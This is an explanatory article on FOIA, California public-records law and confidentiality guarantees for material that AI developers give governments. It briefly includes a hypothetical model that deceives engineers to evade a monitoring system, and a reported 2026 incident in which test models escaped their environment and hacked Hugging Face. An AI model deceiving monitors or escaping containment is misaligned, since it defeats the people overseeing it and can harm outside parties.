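# Confidentiality guarantees and public-records exemptions in government access to AI labs

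## What are public-records laws, and what changes when an AI lab hands material to a government?

A public-records law lets anyone request documents that a government body holds, and requires that body to release them unless an exemption applies. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers federal agencies in the United States, and the California Public Records Act covers state and local agencies in California. These laws now matter to AI because governments have begun to collect information from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. If a developer gives a government a document it would never publish, a journalist or competitor may be able to request it. Developers therefore look for a confidentiality guarantee, meaning any legal or contractual promise that a government will not disclose what a company gives or shows it.

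### The default rule

FOIA is part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. An agency must promptly make a record available to "any person" whose request reasonably describes it. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, normally with ten more in unusual circumstances, and must give its reasons. A requester who is refused can appeal to the head of the agency and then sue in federal court. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the disputed records in private, and the agency has the burden of justifying its refusal.

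The statute lists nine exemptions, and four of them come up repeatedly with AI. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers material that another statute keeps secret. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Exemption 5 covers privileged internal papers, such as deliberations and legal advice. Even when a record fits an exemption, the agency can withhold it only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the non-exempt parts that it can reasonably separate, a rule known as segregability.

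California starts from the same presumption. *California Public Records Act Primer* (Chadwick, Loy and colleagues, 2023) explains that anyone may request records without living in the state or giving a name. The agency has 10 calendar days to respond and can take 14 more in unusual circumstances. Besides many specific exemptions, the law has a catch-all for cases where the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Public records include any writing about the public's business that an agency "prepared, owned, used, or retained", regardless of who wrote it (Public.Law, *Government Code section 7920.530*, 2025).

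Neither law gives anyone a right to search a private company's own files. Courts have consistently held that private corporations are not agencies under FOIA, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act. The public can request a developer's evaluation of its own model only once an agency has taken a copy. An agency's legal power to demand the evaluation is not enough, because the Supreme Court has declined to extend FOIA to records that an agency could have obtained but did not. If an inspector reads a company's files but takes nothing away, the public may therefore have nothing to request.

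### What labs provide, and what becomes a record

A document is an "agency record" under FOIA if the agency created or obtained it and controls it at the time of the request. The agency's actual use of the document often determines whether it has control. The Department of Justice guide lists four factors that the federal appeals court in Washington considers: whether the document's creator meant to give up control, whether the agency can use and dispose of the document as it sees fit, how far staff read or relied on it, and how far they integrated it into the agency's files.

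Written submissions are the easiest material to classify as public records. They include safety documents (a developer's account of how it tests models and limits their risks), incident reports and risk assessments. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for the last two. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident (one of the serious events the law defines) to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use (the developer's use of its own model inside the company). Large developers also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES keeps and uses these documents, so they meet California's definition of a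 public record and can be withheld from requesters only because SB 53 expressly exempts them.

It is harder to say how public-records laws apply to government access to an unreleased model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework through which developers can give the federal government access to "covered frontier models", those that the government designates for review before release. The text in the Federal Register makes this access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor interprets the arrangement, which lasts up to 30 days, as putting a pre-release copy of the model in government hands. The order itself says "access", which could also mean testing the model over a connection to the developer's servers. In that case, the agency never obtains the model's weights, the numbers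 that make up a trained system. It holds only the questions its staff put to the model, the answers they saved and the scores they calculated.

Courts have decided case by case whether software is a record, so even a full copy of a model might not count as one. One court found that video-conferencing software was not a record because it revealed nothing about the agency's structure or decisions. Another found that a program built around the database of one agency study was a record. A legal research database also fell outside FOIA because its licence terms denied the agency control over it. A general-purpose model looks closer to the conferencing software than to the study program. The agency's own test results are more likely to count as records, since agency staff create them and use them to reach decisions.

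Officials do not create a record just by seeing or hearing something on a visit. One version of the Defense Department's FOIA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes an individual's memory and oral communication from the meaning of "record". A private notebook that an official keeps for convenience may be a personal record, but a trip report that colleagues read and act on is an agency record.

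Whether FOIA applies also depends on which office holds the record. FOIA covers offices around the President that exercise substantial authority of their own, but not the President's immediate staff or units that only advise and assist. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by then renamed CAISSI, had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models under agreements with developers. A FOIA request can reach a written briefing if the Commerce Department has a copy in its files, but not an oral briefing or a paper that exists only in a purely advisory office.

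### Company secrets and government secrets

*Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sets a three-part test for trade secrets. The information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret. The federal definition in the U.S. Code (2021) extends to methods, processes, designs and computer code, so it easily covers a developer's training methods. A test result showing that a model misbehaved fits less well, because information can embarrass a company without being valuable to a competitor. However, Exemption 4 also protects confidential commercial information that falls short of a trade secret. Publishing an unrepaired vulnerability could also help an attacker, whether or not the information has any market value.

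Government secrets are the rules officials apply, the findings they reach and the decisions they take. FOIA requires agencies to disclose some of this material even if nobody requests it. They must publish their substantive rules of general applicability and statements of general policy in the Federal Register, and make staff instructions that affect the public available for inspection.

The dispute over the White House's testing framework concerns this second category. The administration finalized the framework in August 2026. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested information about the framework's contents, legal basis and participating companies, and described the lawsuit that followed in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government refused to release any of the 30 records it found, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework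 Records* (2026), an account of the official letter and index by Bot Mutiny, a small outlet. The government withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, but did not cite Exemption 4, which protects company secrets.

Many documents contain both kinds of secret. A CAISI report on a model might describe the developer's unreleased safeguards in one paragraph and the government's assessment of them in the next. A reason to withhold the first paragraph doesn't automatically justify withholding the second, and segregability exists for documents like this.

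### Who gets to see it

Material that an AI lab gives a government can reach three audiences: the agency, the legislature and the public. A confidentiality guarantee can stop disclosure at different points along the way. The agency sees whatever a law or agreement entitles it to see. Legislators may still have access to material that is withheld from the public. Under the U.S. Code, FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". California's Legislature can receive reports from agencies, and its own records are covered by a different access law from the one that covers agency records.

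Legislators still have to know what to ask for. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office concerns reports that the government had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports were right, the change affected Congress as well as the public, because members had been able to read the findings without requesting them.

People already use public-records requests to learn about government and AI. Law Street Media's *FOIAengine* counted well over 100 AI-related requests during part of 2025, including 36 from news media and 25 from nonprofits. The count covers only agencies that issue monthly logs, and it comes from a company that sells FOIA data. Most of the requests *FOIAengine* describes concerned the government's own use of AI, such as a chatbot at the Food and Drug Administration, and few sought material about the developers' models.

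### Four tools of secrecy

**Statutory exemptions.** A legislature writes an exemption, and an agency applies it record by record. The requester can challenge the agency's decision in court. Protection generally lasts as long as the record meets the exemption's conditions, so a trade secret loses protection if it becomes common knowledge. However, Congress limited the privilege covering government deliberations to 25 years. An exemption often allows an agency to withhold a record without requiring it to. In California, as Chadwick and colleagues point out, an agency may generally release an exempt record unless another law prohibits it.

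**Nondisclosure terms** are contract clauses that limit who may see, use or publish information shared under an agreement. The company and the agency negotiate them, including how long they last, and an outsider normally has no standing to challenge them. They restrain officials who might otherwise publish or discuss the information. They offer less protection against a FOIA request, because an agency may withhold records only on grounds in the statute, and a contract is not one of them. The terms may still help a developer indirectly, by supporting a claim that information is confidential under Exemption 4 or by denying the agency the control that would make a document an agency record subject to FOIA.

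Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official with classification authority decides whether to classify information. An August 2009 draft of that order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), limits classification to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A developer's private research cannot be classified merely because it is sensitive, but the results of government tests can be. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that under Executive Order 14409, a classified benchmarking process determines which models count as covered.

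A person who can identify a classified document precisely enough may ask the agency that originated it to review it for declassification, under the White House's *Sec. 3.5. Mandatory Declassification Review* (2010). An interagency panel hears appeals, according to The IT Law Wiki, and a judge in a FOIA case can examine whether the classification was proper. The White House's *Sec. 3.3 Automatic Declassification* (2010) declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years, with exceptions.

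When an AI developer publishes a document, it decides what to black out. If no agency holds the full version, a records request cannot recover the missing passages, and any challenge has to come from a regulator or court with the power to demand the original. A federal agency that redacts a record, by contrast, must normally mark how much it deleted and under which exemption.

### One incident report, from lab to requester

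Suppose that on 3 March an invented developer, Larkfield, discovers that a model its engineers use internally has deceived them to get round a monitoring system. Its security team writes a 40-page report, with diagrams of the monitor and the exact steps the model used to defeat it. No public-records law applies to the report yet, because no government agency has a copy.

Larkfield concludes that this was a critical safety incident and sends Cal OES the short report by 18 March. A reporter asks for the report, and Cal OES refuses because SB 53's exemption applies as soon as the report arrives. The reporter could sue, but would have only a narrow argument about whether the document is the type SB 53 exempts.

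Larkfield also gives CAISI the full investigation under nondisclosure terms, which stop the testers from publishing it. When the reporter files a FOIA request, the Commerce Department needs an exemption to withhold the investigation; the contract is not enough. The most plausible is Exemption 4, for the diagrams. The department must still release any separable part that no exemption covers, perhaps the date and a general description of the event. If the case goes to court, the reporter can press for a Vaughn index, a list in which the agency describes each withheld record and states the exemption it relies on. Experienced requesters ask for one earlier. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) demanded an index at the outset, along with an estimate of how much of any mixed document was exempt and where the exempt parts were.

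Cal OES may also forward Larkfield's short report to the federal government. SB 53's exemption refers only to the California Public Records Act, so a federal agency would need a separate ground under FOIA to withhold its copy.

Meanwhile, the National Security Agency repeats the attack on other companies' models as part of the classified benchmarking, and Exemption 1 now protects the results. Larkfield may not see them either, since the executive order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate". In June the company publishes its own account of the incident with four pages blacked out. The reporter has that account and the few lines the Commerce Department separated out for release. A state legislator may have the original incident report if Cal OES or the Attorney General chose to pass it on, which SB 53 permits but does not require.

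## Why do AI developers ask for confidentiality before giving officials access?

A developer that gives a document to an agency can no longer control who reads it. Officials may forward it, a court may order its release, or a hacker may steal it from the agency's servers. If no law requires the company to share the document, it can avoid these risks by keeping it, and then neither officials nor the public learn anything from it. Developers can therefore argue that the public loses little from a promise of secrecy, because without the promise the government would not have the document at all.

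### What developers fear

Developers' most familiar worry is that competitors will see what they disclose. A rival that learns how a company trained its model can skip the failed experiments that came first, and even a schedule of training runs is valuable. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, proposed that companies report very large training runs every quarter, including runs planned for the next six months. Under the proposal, BIS would then ask about training activities, the protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws (Federal Register, 2024). A competitor with those answers would know what other companies were building and roughly when to expect it. Removing the companies' names would not have helped much, since BIS estimated that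 at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds.

Disclosure can also end a company's legal protection, because a training method is no longer a trade secret once an agency publishes it. Sharing the method with an agency without conditions carries a smaller risk, since a rival later accused of stealing it could argue that the company was careless. Companies therefore have a reason to want a written promise of confidentiality before they send anything.

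Attackers could use a safety report as a set of instructions. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google opposed mandatory disclosures that would give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting round a model's protections. A useful report on a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards, has to describe the input. That description may also expose other companies' models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that people can reuse jailbreaks of one language model against many others. Tests for dangerous capabilities raise a similar problem, since a record of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain the help it gave.

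One reason developers ask for confidentiality is that descriptions of their security would be useful to thieves. Anthropic (2025) told the White House's science office that the theft of a single frontier model could seriously damage US export controls, because the thief would gain a model trained on chips that the controls are meant to deny. This is one of the better reasons for secrecy because theft could harm the public as well as the company.

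Plaintiffs' lawyers would want a developer's candid risk assessments. In a negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and an engineer's note that a safeguard fails one time in fifty would help show that. If officials hold that note, a lawyer might get it through a public-records request before filing a suit. Company lawyers may respond by telling engineers to write less down. An exemption from public-records law protects the company only partly, because once a suit begins, the plaintiff can seek the company's own copy through discovery, the court process for obtaining the other side's documents.

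The company that looks most carefully for problems may get the worst press. Suppose one developer monitors its models closely and reports twelve incidents in a year, while another barely monitors and reports two. A newspaper that ranks them by number of incidents will put the careful company last. If customers and investors trust the ranking, developers have a reason to monitor their models less closely.

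### What they have asked for

The 2024 Commerce proposal already included a confidentiality guarantee. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat it under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which prohibits disclosure unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense.

Trade groups still wanted an explicit reference to FOIA. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked BIS to state that the reports would be exempt, and argued that such measures would "foster trust between BIS and the private sector". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted reports "made confidential, kept securely and exempt from potential Freedom of Information Act requests". A Commerce rule could not have added an exemption to the statute, but companies would have known in advance how BIS interpreted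 the existing ones.

Commenters worried about hackers as well as public-records requesters. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) cited recent breaches of government-held data and objected to sending sensitive material by email, as BIS had proposed for the quarterly notifications. It asked BIS to collect less data and to store it in an isolated system with strict access controls. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, supported robust reporting and recommended tiers of confidentiality in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC*. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

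That year's submissions on the administration's AI Action Plan dealt more with voluntary access. OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" in exchange for an easier path to government contracts, "strong protections for any company information shared during these partnerships", and relief from state AI laws. In an interview covered by Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, could be the main point of contact.

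Google asked the US government to oppose foreign and domestic disclosure rules that "require divulging trade secrets" or let competitors copy products. As an alternative, it offered model cards and technical reports, summaries that developers already publish. It also wanted an international norm of "home government" testing, which Fortune (2025) described as letting only a company's home government evaluate its models deeply. Google said this would spare companies repeated tests, but it would also reduce the number of governments holding their secrets.

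Anthropic was more open to mandatory testing by developers, which it supported if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks. The secrecy it requested was partly to protect the government's information. It wanted classified and unclassified channels for sharing threat intelligence, and faster security clearances for industry staff.

By 2026 OpenAI was also accepting more obligations. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on state safety laws. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois among those laws. Under the proposal, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models whether or not developers agreed. But CAISI could not approve or block a release, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

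Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. These evaluators are private, so the companies would have had this concern even if FOIA did not exist.

### A worked decision

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose model got around its monitoring system, has written a 60-page assessment of how well a new model can break into computer networks. No law requires Larkfield to share the assessment. Its managers will share it if the benefit of sharing (*B*) exceeds the chance that the assessment becomes public (*p*) multiplied by the loss that would cause (*L*), or *B* > *p* × *L*.

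A developer might value government testers' advice on its full assessment at $2 million, since the testers may catch a flaw before launch, but expect to lose $30 million if the assessment became public. Without a confidentiality guarantee, it might put the chance of release at 10%. The expected loss is then $3 million, so the developer withholds the document. If a guarantee lowers the chance to 2%, the remaining risk being leaks and theft, the expected loss falls to $600,000, so sharing becomes worthwhile. The break-even point is a 6.7% chance of release.

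Larkfield could also send a five-page summary without the technical detail. The advice it would get in return is worth only $1.2 million, but publication of the summary would cost the company only $5 million.

| Larkfield's choice | Net value without a guarantee | Net value with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Share the full assessment | –$1.0 million | +$1.4 million |
| Share the summary | +$0.7 million | +$1.1 million |
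| Share nothing | $0 | $0 |

If officials guarantee confidentiality, Larkfield sends them the full assessment, which gives them 55 more pages than the summary they would otherwise receive.

Now suppose a law requires the full assessment, and Larkfield expects a $5 million penalty if it files nothing. It will file even without a guarantee, because losing $1 million is better than losing $5 million. The guarantee is worth $2.4 million to Larkfield, but officials would receive the same document without it. If the law requires only the summary, however, the guarantee persuades Larkfield to send more than the law requires.

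Real companies can't estimate these figures so precisely, and a guarantee reduces only part of the risk. A FOIA exemption makes release to a requester less likely but doesn't stop hackers, which is why SIIA and CCIA also asked for secure storage.

### How long the secrets need to last

Some information needs protection for years. A training method keeps its value until competitors discover it or move on to something better. Detailed instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous even after the developer has fixed the model that produced them. The layout of a company's security defences is sensitive for as long as it relies on them.

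A launch plan loses most of its sensitivity on launch day, and a vulnerability often needs to stay secret only until someone fixes it. In 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside the UK AI Security Institute, to find security problems in the companies' systems. According to NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, both companies then published blog posts describing the resulting improvements. Disclosure is harder to time when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, as with the shared jailbreaks that Bommasani and colleagues describe, because one company's fix leaves the other models exposed. The other developers need to hear about the flaw before the public does, and a confidentiality guarantee that stops an agency from telling them would prolong the danger.

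Other information is mainly embarrassing, such as the fact that an incident happened, a failed safety test, or a company's breach of its own policy. The company may lose customers if this information is published, but those customers may be right to leave. Companies can also define trade secrets too broadly. Spivack (2026), in *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets*, writes that AI companies seeking permission for data centers press state and local governments to invoke the trade-secret exemption "at nearly every turn". She is a critic of the practice and is writing about building projects, not safety reports, but companies have the same incentive wherever they can decide what counts as their own secrets.

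A guarantee that covered only technical secrets would be fairer to the public, but it might not persuade a developer to share voluntarily. Suppose half of Larkfield's $30 million loss would come from copying and attacks, and half from embarrassment. A narrow guarantee cuts the chance of release to 2% for the technical information but leaves it at 10% for the embarrassing information. The expected loss is then $1.8 million, so sharing the full assessment is worth $200,000. Sharing the summary, which contains no technical detail, is still worth $700,000, so Larkfield sends the summary. A government that relies on voluntary sharing may therefore have to protect some embarrassing information in order to receive technical information.

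### Does secrecy produce candour?

A developer may withhold information from officials for reasons unrelated to publication. An official who reads an alarming assessment might delay a contract, demand changes or recommend new legislation, and confidentiality doesn't prevent any of these. OpenAI's proposal to leave CAISI without the power to block releases addresses this fear of official action, but it also makes the regulator weaker.

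Confidentiality can make a company franker, but it also makes omissions harder to catch because fewer people see what the company submits. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from technology, and they recommend that policy often favour public disclosure. They accept that disclosure only to an agency or a certified auditor is sometimes appropriate, but want someone independent to verify developers' claims.

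Officials can get fuller answers by checking what companies tell them. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to clarify one. The Defense Production Act also authorizes the government to inspect records and take sworn testimony. These powers work whether or not the answers stay secret, but officials need staff who know what to ask.

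Developers sometimes disclose bad news even when no law requires it and no one has promised them confidentiality. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, but OpenAI revealed it anyway, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of voluntary openness than it seems, because the attack had an outside victim and OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep it secret. Disclosure of an escape that harmed only the developer's own systems would be stronger evidence.

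Openness can also benefit developers. OpenAI later asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's view that the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favours safety, and could burden smaller competitors. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publicly disclosed and independently verified safety practices could reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits and push others to match them. If they are right, developers overestimate what they lose from publication. Aviation and other industries have used promises of confidentiality for much longer, and their participation records are better evidence than either side's predictions.

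### Why mandatory laws contain guarantees too

In a voluntary programme, the government offers confidentiality to get the company's consent. When a law compels disclosure, the government doesn't need consent, so a confidentiality guarantee needs another justification.

One reason is political. Companies can lobby against a bill that would require them to file reports, even if they couldn't refuse to file once it became law. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, which passed after amendments that addressed some industry objections. When legislators promise to protect trade secrets, they remove an argument that opponents could use against the whole bill.

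A confidentiality guarantee can also improve answers whose content the law cannot specify in advance. Besides its listed topics, the 2024 proposal allowed BIS to ask for "other information" about safety, reliability and national security. A company could answer such a question in one paragraph or ten pages, and a lawyer who expects the answer to become public has reason to cut it to the legal minimum. SIIA told BIS that its members wanted room for open-ended answers, for instance to explain that many safeguards are in the application built on a model as well as in the model itself.

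Mandatory reporting laws have gaps. Because SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could choose how much to reveal. A confidentiality guarantee that protects only required reports would give companies no extra reason to tell officials about events legislators failed to foresee.

When the law compels a company to share information with the state, there is more reason to keep a training method confidential, because the company can no longer protect it by declining to share. But there is less reason to conceal a failed safeguard, since the state would have received that information even without promising confidentiality.

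## How does United States federal law keep a company's submissions secret?

From 1992 to 2019, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave more protection to information that companies volunteered than to information they had to submit. In 2019, the Supreme Court adopted a single test that is easier for companies to meet. That test applies to most of what an AI developer might give a federal agency. Separate statutes protect some submissions more strongly, and an official who leaks a company's secrets can go to prison.

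### How courts came to define "confidential"

FOIA does not define "trade secret" or "confidential", the two terms Exemption 4 depends on. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains that courts use one of two definitions of a trade secret. The D.C. Circuit adopted the narrower one in 1983. That definition requires a direct link between the secret and the making of a product, so it would cover a training method but probably not a launch date. Most disputes are therefore about whether commercial information is confidential.

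In FOIA's early years, some courts asked whether the government had promised secrecy, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*. The D.C. Circuit adopted a different test in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), after a conservation group asked for the financial records of businesses with concessions in national parks. Information was confidential under this test if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or would cause the submitter substantial competitive harm, which did not include mere embarrassment.

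The court began to treat voluntary submissions differently in a case about the nuclear industry's safety reports. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which compiled reports on equipment failures and operators' errors. The institute gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the NRC not release them without the institute's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, requested the reports in 1984, and the litigation lasted eight years.

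In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit sided with the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that companies had to submit, but held that volunteered information would count as confidential, without proof of harm, if the submitter did not customarily release it to the public. The majority reasoned that an agency can keep demanding required reports after publishing earlier ones, whereas a company can stop volunteering information if the agency publishes it.

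Critical Mass objected that an agency and an industry could agree to make reports voluntary to hide them, even if the agency had the power to demand them. The majority replied that FOIA doesn't require agencies to regulate in whatever way would make the most information public. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she wanted judges to assess the harm from disclosure objectively instead of deferring to an industry's habits. Under the 1992 rule, a government that chose voluntary AI testing over mandatory reporting would also have weakened the public's claim to see what developers submitted.

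In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the 1974 test, along with the distinction between voluntary and required submissions. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating store received in food-stamp payments. The department predicted competitive harm, but the trial judge found its evidence speculative and ordered the release. The department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade group took over the case and won. The Court found no mention of competitive harm in FOIA's text and held that "confidential" had its ordinary meaning of private or secret.

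Commercial or financial information is now confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. This test depends largely on how the company behaves before release, whereas the old test depended on what would happen afterward. A developer that never publishes failed safety tests can cite that practice as evidence that the next one is confidential, while a more open developer may have a weaker claim.

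### Does the government have to promise secrecy?

The Supreme Court didn't decide whether information can be confidential without an assurance of privacy, because the Agriculture Department had clearly given one in its regulations. The Department of Justice told agencies to consider both conditions while the law remained unsettled, in guidance that Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* dates to October 2019. An agency can give an assurance explicitly, in a regulation, website notice or letter, or imply one through its past practice. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* interprets the guidance to mean that no assurance is currently required when a company submits information. But companies normally can't claim that information was confidential if the agency told them beforehand that it would publish it.

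A general promise of openness is not enough to override confidentiality. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the passengers' advocacy group Flyers Rights Education Fund requested the documents behind the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decision to let the plane fly again. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. The agency's head had promised Congress transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), Judge Tatel wrote for the D.C. Circuit that neither man had explicitly committed to releasing these documents.

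The Boeing case is a close precedent for AI evaluations because the regulator relied on a company's secret technical evidence to decide whether a product was safe. Boeing had admitted that its employees deceived the FAA about the software involved in the crashes, but this didn't weaken its claim to secrecy, because Exemption 4 has no public-interest test. Some other laws do have this test, which requires protected information to be released if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy.

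Flyers Rights also wanted comments written by FAA staff. The court let the agency withhold them to the extent that they revealed Boeing's information, even if the FAA had analysed or reworded it. The group also argued that Boeing's methods of demonstrating compliance had become "secret law", rules that an agency applies but conceals. Tatel answered that these methods weren't law because they bound nobody else. He left open whether the ban on secret law limits Exemption 4 at all. A court would probably treat a developer's private method of passing a federal safety test the same way, but there is a much stronger argument that the government's own pass mark is law.

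Information must also be commercial. In a 2025 case summarized in *FOIA Court Case Update* (Heise and Huff, 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that federal contractors' workforce diversity reports were not commercial, because they were neither made for sale nor about business or trade in the way that sales figures are. Under that reasoning, a test of a product that a developer sells looks commercial. A requester could more easily dispute that label for a report on how an AI system behaved in an internal tool that the company will never sell.

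### The return of the harm test

In 2016 Congress amended FOIA to require that an agency foresee harm from disclosure before withholding a record. The newspaper filed its food-stamp request before the amendment, so *Argus Leader* didn't apply the new requirement. Justice Stephen Breyer, in a partial dissent, would have interpreted Exemption 4 itself to require genuine harm to the owner's business. Several courts have since interpreted the 2016 rule in almost the same words.

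A federal judge in Washington applied this rule to Tesla in March 2026, after the *Washington Post* sued the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for crash data on cars with driver-assistance systems. The judge allowed NHTSA to withhold the software versions and crash narratives that Tesla had reported, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), but did not approve withholding Tesla's "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The parties still disputed whether releasing it would cause foreseeable harm, which the judge described as genuine harm to the submitter's business that would discourage others from sharing similar information.

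NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's requests for confidential treatment, and the judge found that Tesla had reasonably relied on those assurances. The assurances were relevant, but an agency's decision to treat information as confidential did not by itself meet the agency's burden under FOIA. The outcome depended on how each company actually handled its data. Tesla had submitted its own evidence, but NHTSA hadn't justified its redactions of other manufacturers' information.

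Another ruling on the same day, in a case about a medical journal, went against the National Cancer Institute because its witness hadn't explained the basis for knowing the journal's privacy practices. An AI developer that wants a court to protect its submission therefore needs to supply evidence of its own practices and the harm it expects. A nondisclosure agreement is useful evidence for only one of the points the agency must prove.

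### Statutes that keep information secret

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold records that another federal statute protects from disclosure. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion about withholding, or set particular criteria for withholding or name particular types of material to be withheld. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. When such a statute prohibits disclosure, the agency doesn't have to show that a company treated the information as private or that release would cause harm.

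The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly meets these conditions. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as details of malicious software or a security vulnerability, and defensive measures against them. The Act exempts this information from FOIA and state public-records laws when a company shares it with a federal agency for cybersecurity purposes. It also limits lawsuits over the sharing and generally prevents officials from using the information to regulate the company's lawful activities. A developer could use the Act to report a flaw that lets attackers take over its coding agent. The Act probably doesn't cover a test of whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, because that test concerns biology rather than computer security.

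The Act is still in force as of early December 2026. It was due to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap funding package extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the liability protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the Act lapses, its protections will still cover information that companies shared beforehand, but not later submissions.

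The deadline affects GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse announced in July 2026 that works with AI companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Its information sharing depends on the Act's protections, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which quotes a senior official's warning that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

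The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, protects information about the security of vital systems, such as power grids, that a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security with a written request for protection. The information is exempt from FOIA and state public-records laws, and if the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Federal employees who disclose it unlawfully can go to prison. The Act doesn't cover a report sent only to CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, or one that Homeland Security used its legal powers to obtain. It is unclear how much of an AI company's work counts as critical infrastructure.

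Neither law appears in the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), a list of statutes that courts have accepted. The list excludes statutes that no court has considered, so the absence of these two laws doesn't mean judges have rejected them. Both laws explicitly require secrecy, so a court would very likely accept them.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act less clearly qualifies for Exemption 3. The Commerce Department offered it in 2024 as protection for reports on large training runs, and a company can invoke it by asking for confidential treatment. But a court would have to decide whether the limits on the President's power to lift the secrecy are specific enough for the exemption. The only provision of the Act on the Justice Department's list covers filings with the committee that reviews foreign investments.

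Courts have repeatedly accepted the secrecy provision of the Export Control Reform Act. It covers applications for export licences, the decisions on them and related information, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. A developer that applies for permission to give foreign customers a restricted model can therefore expect its application to stay secret. The congressional committees responsible for export controls can still obtain the information on request.

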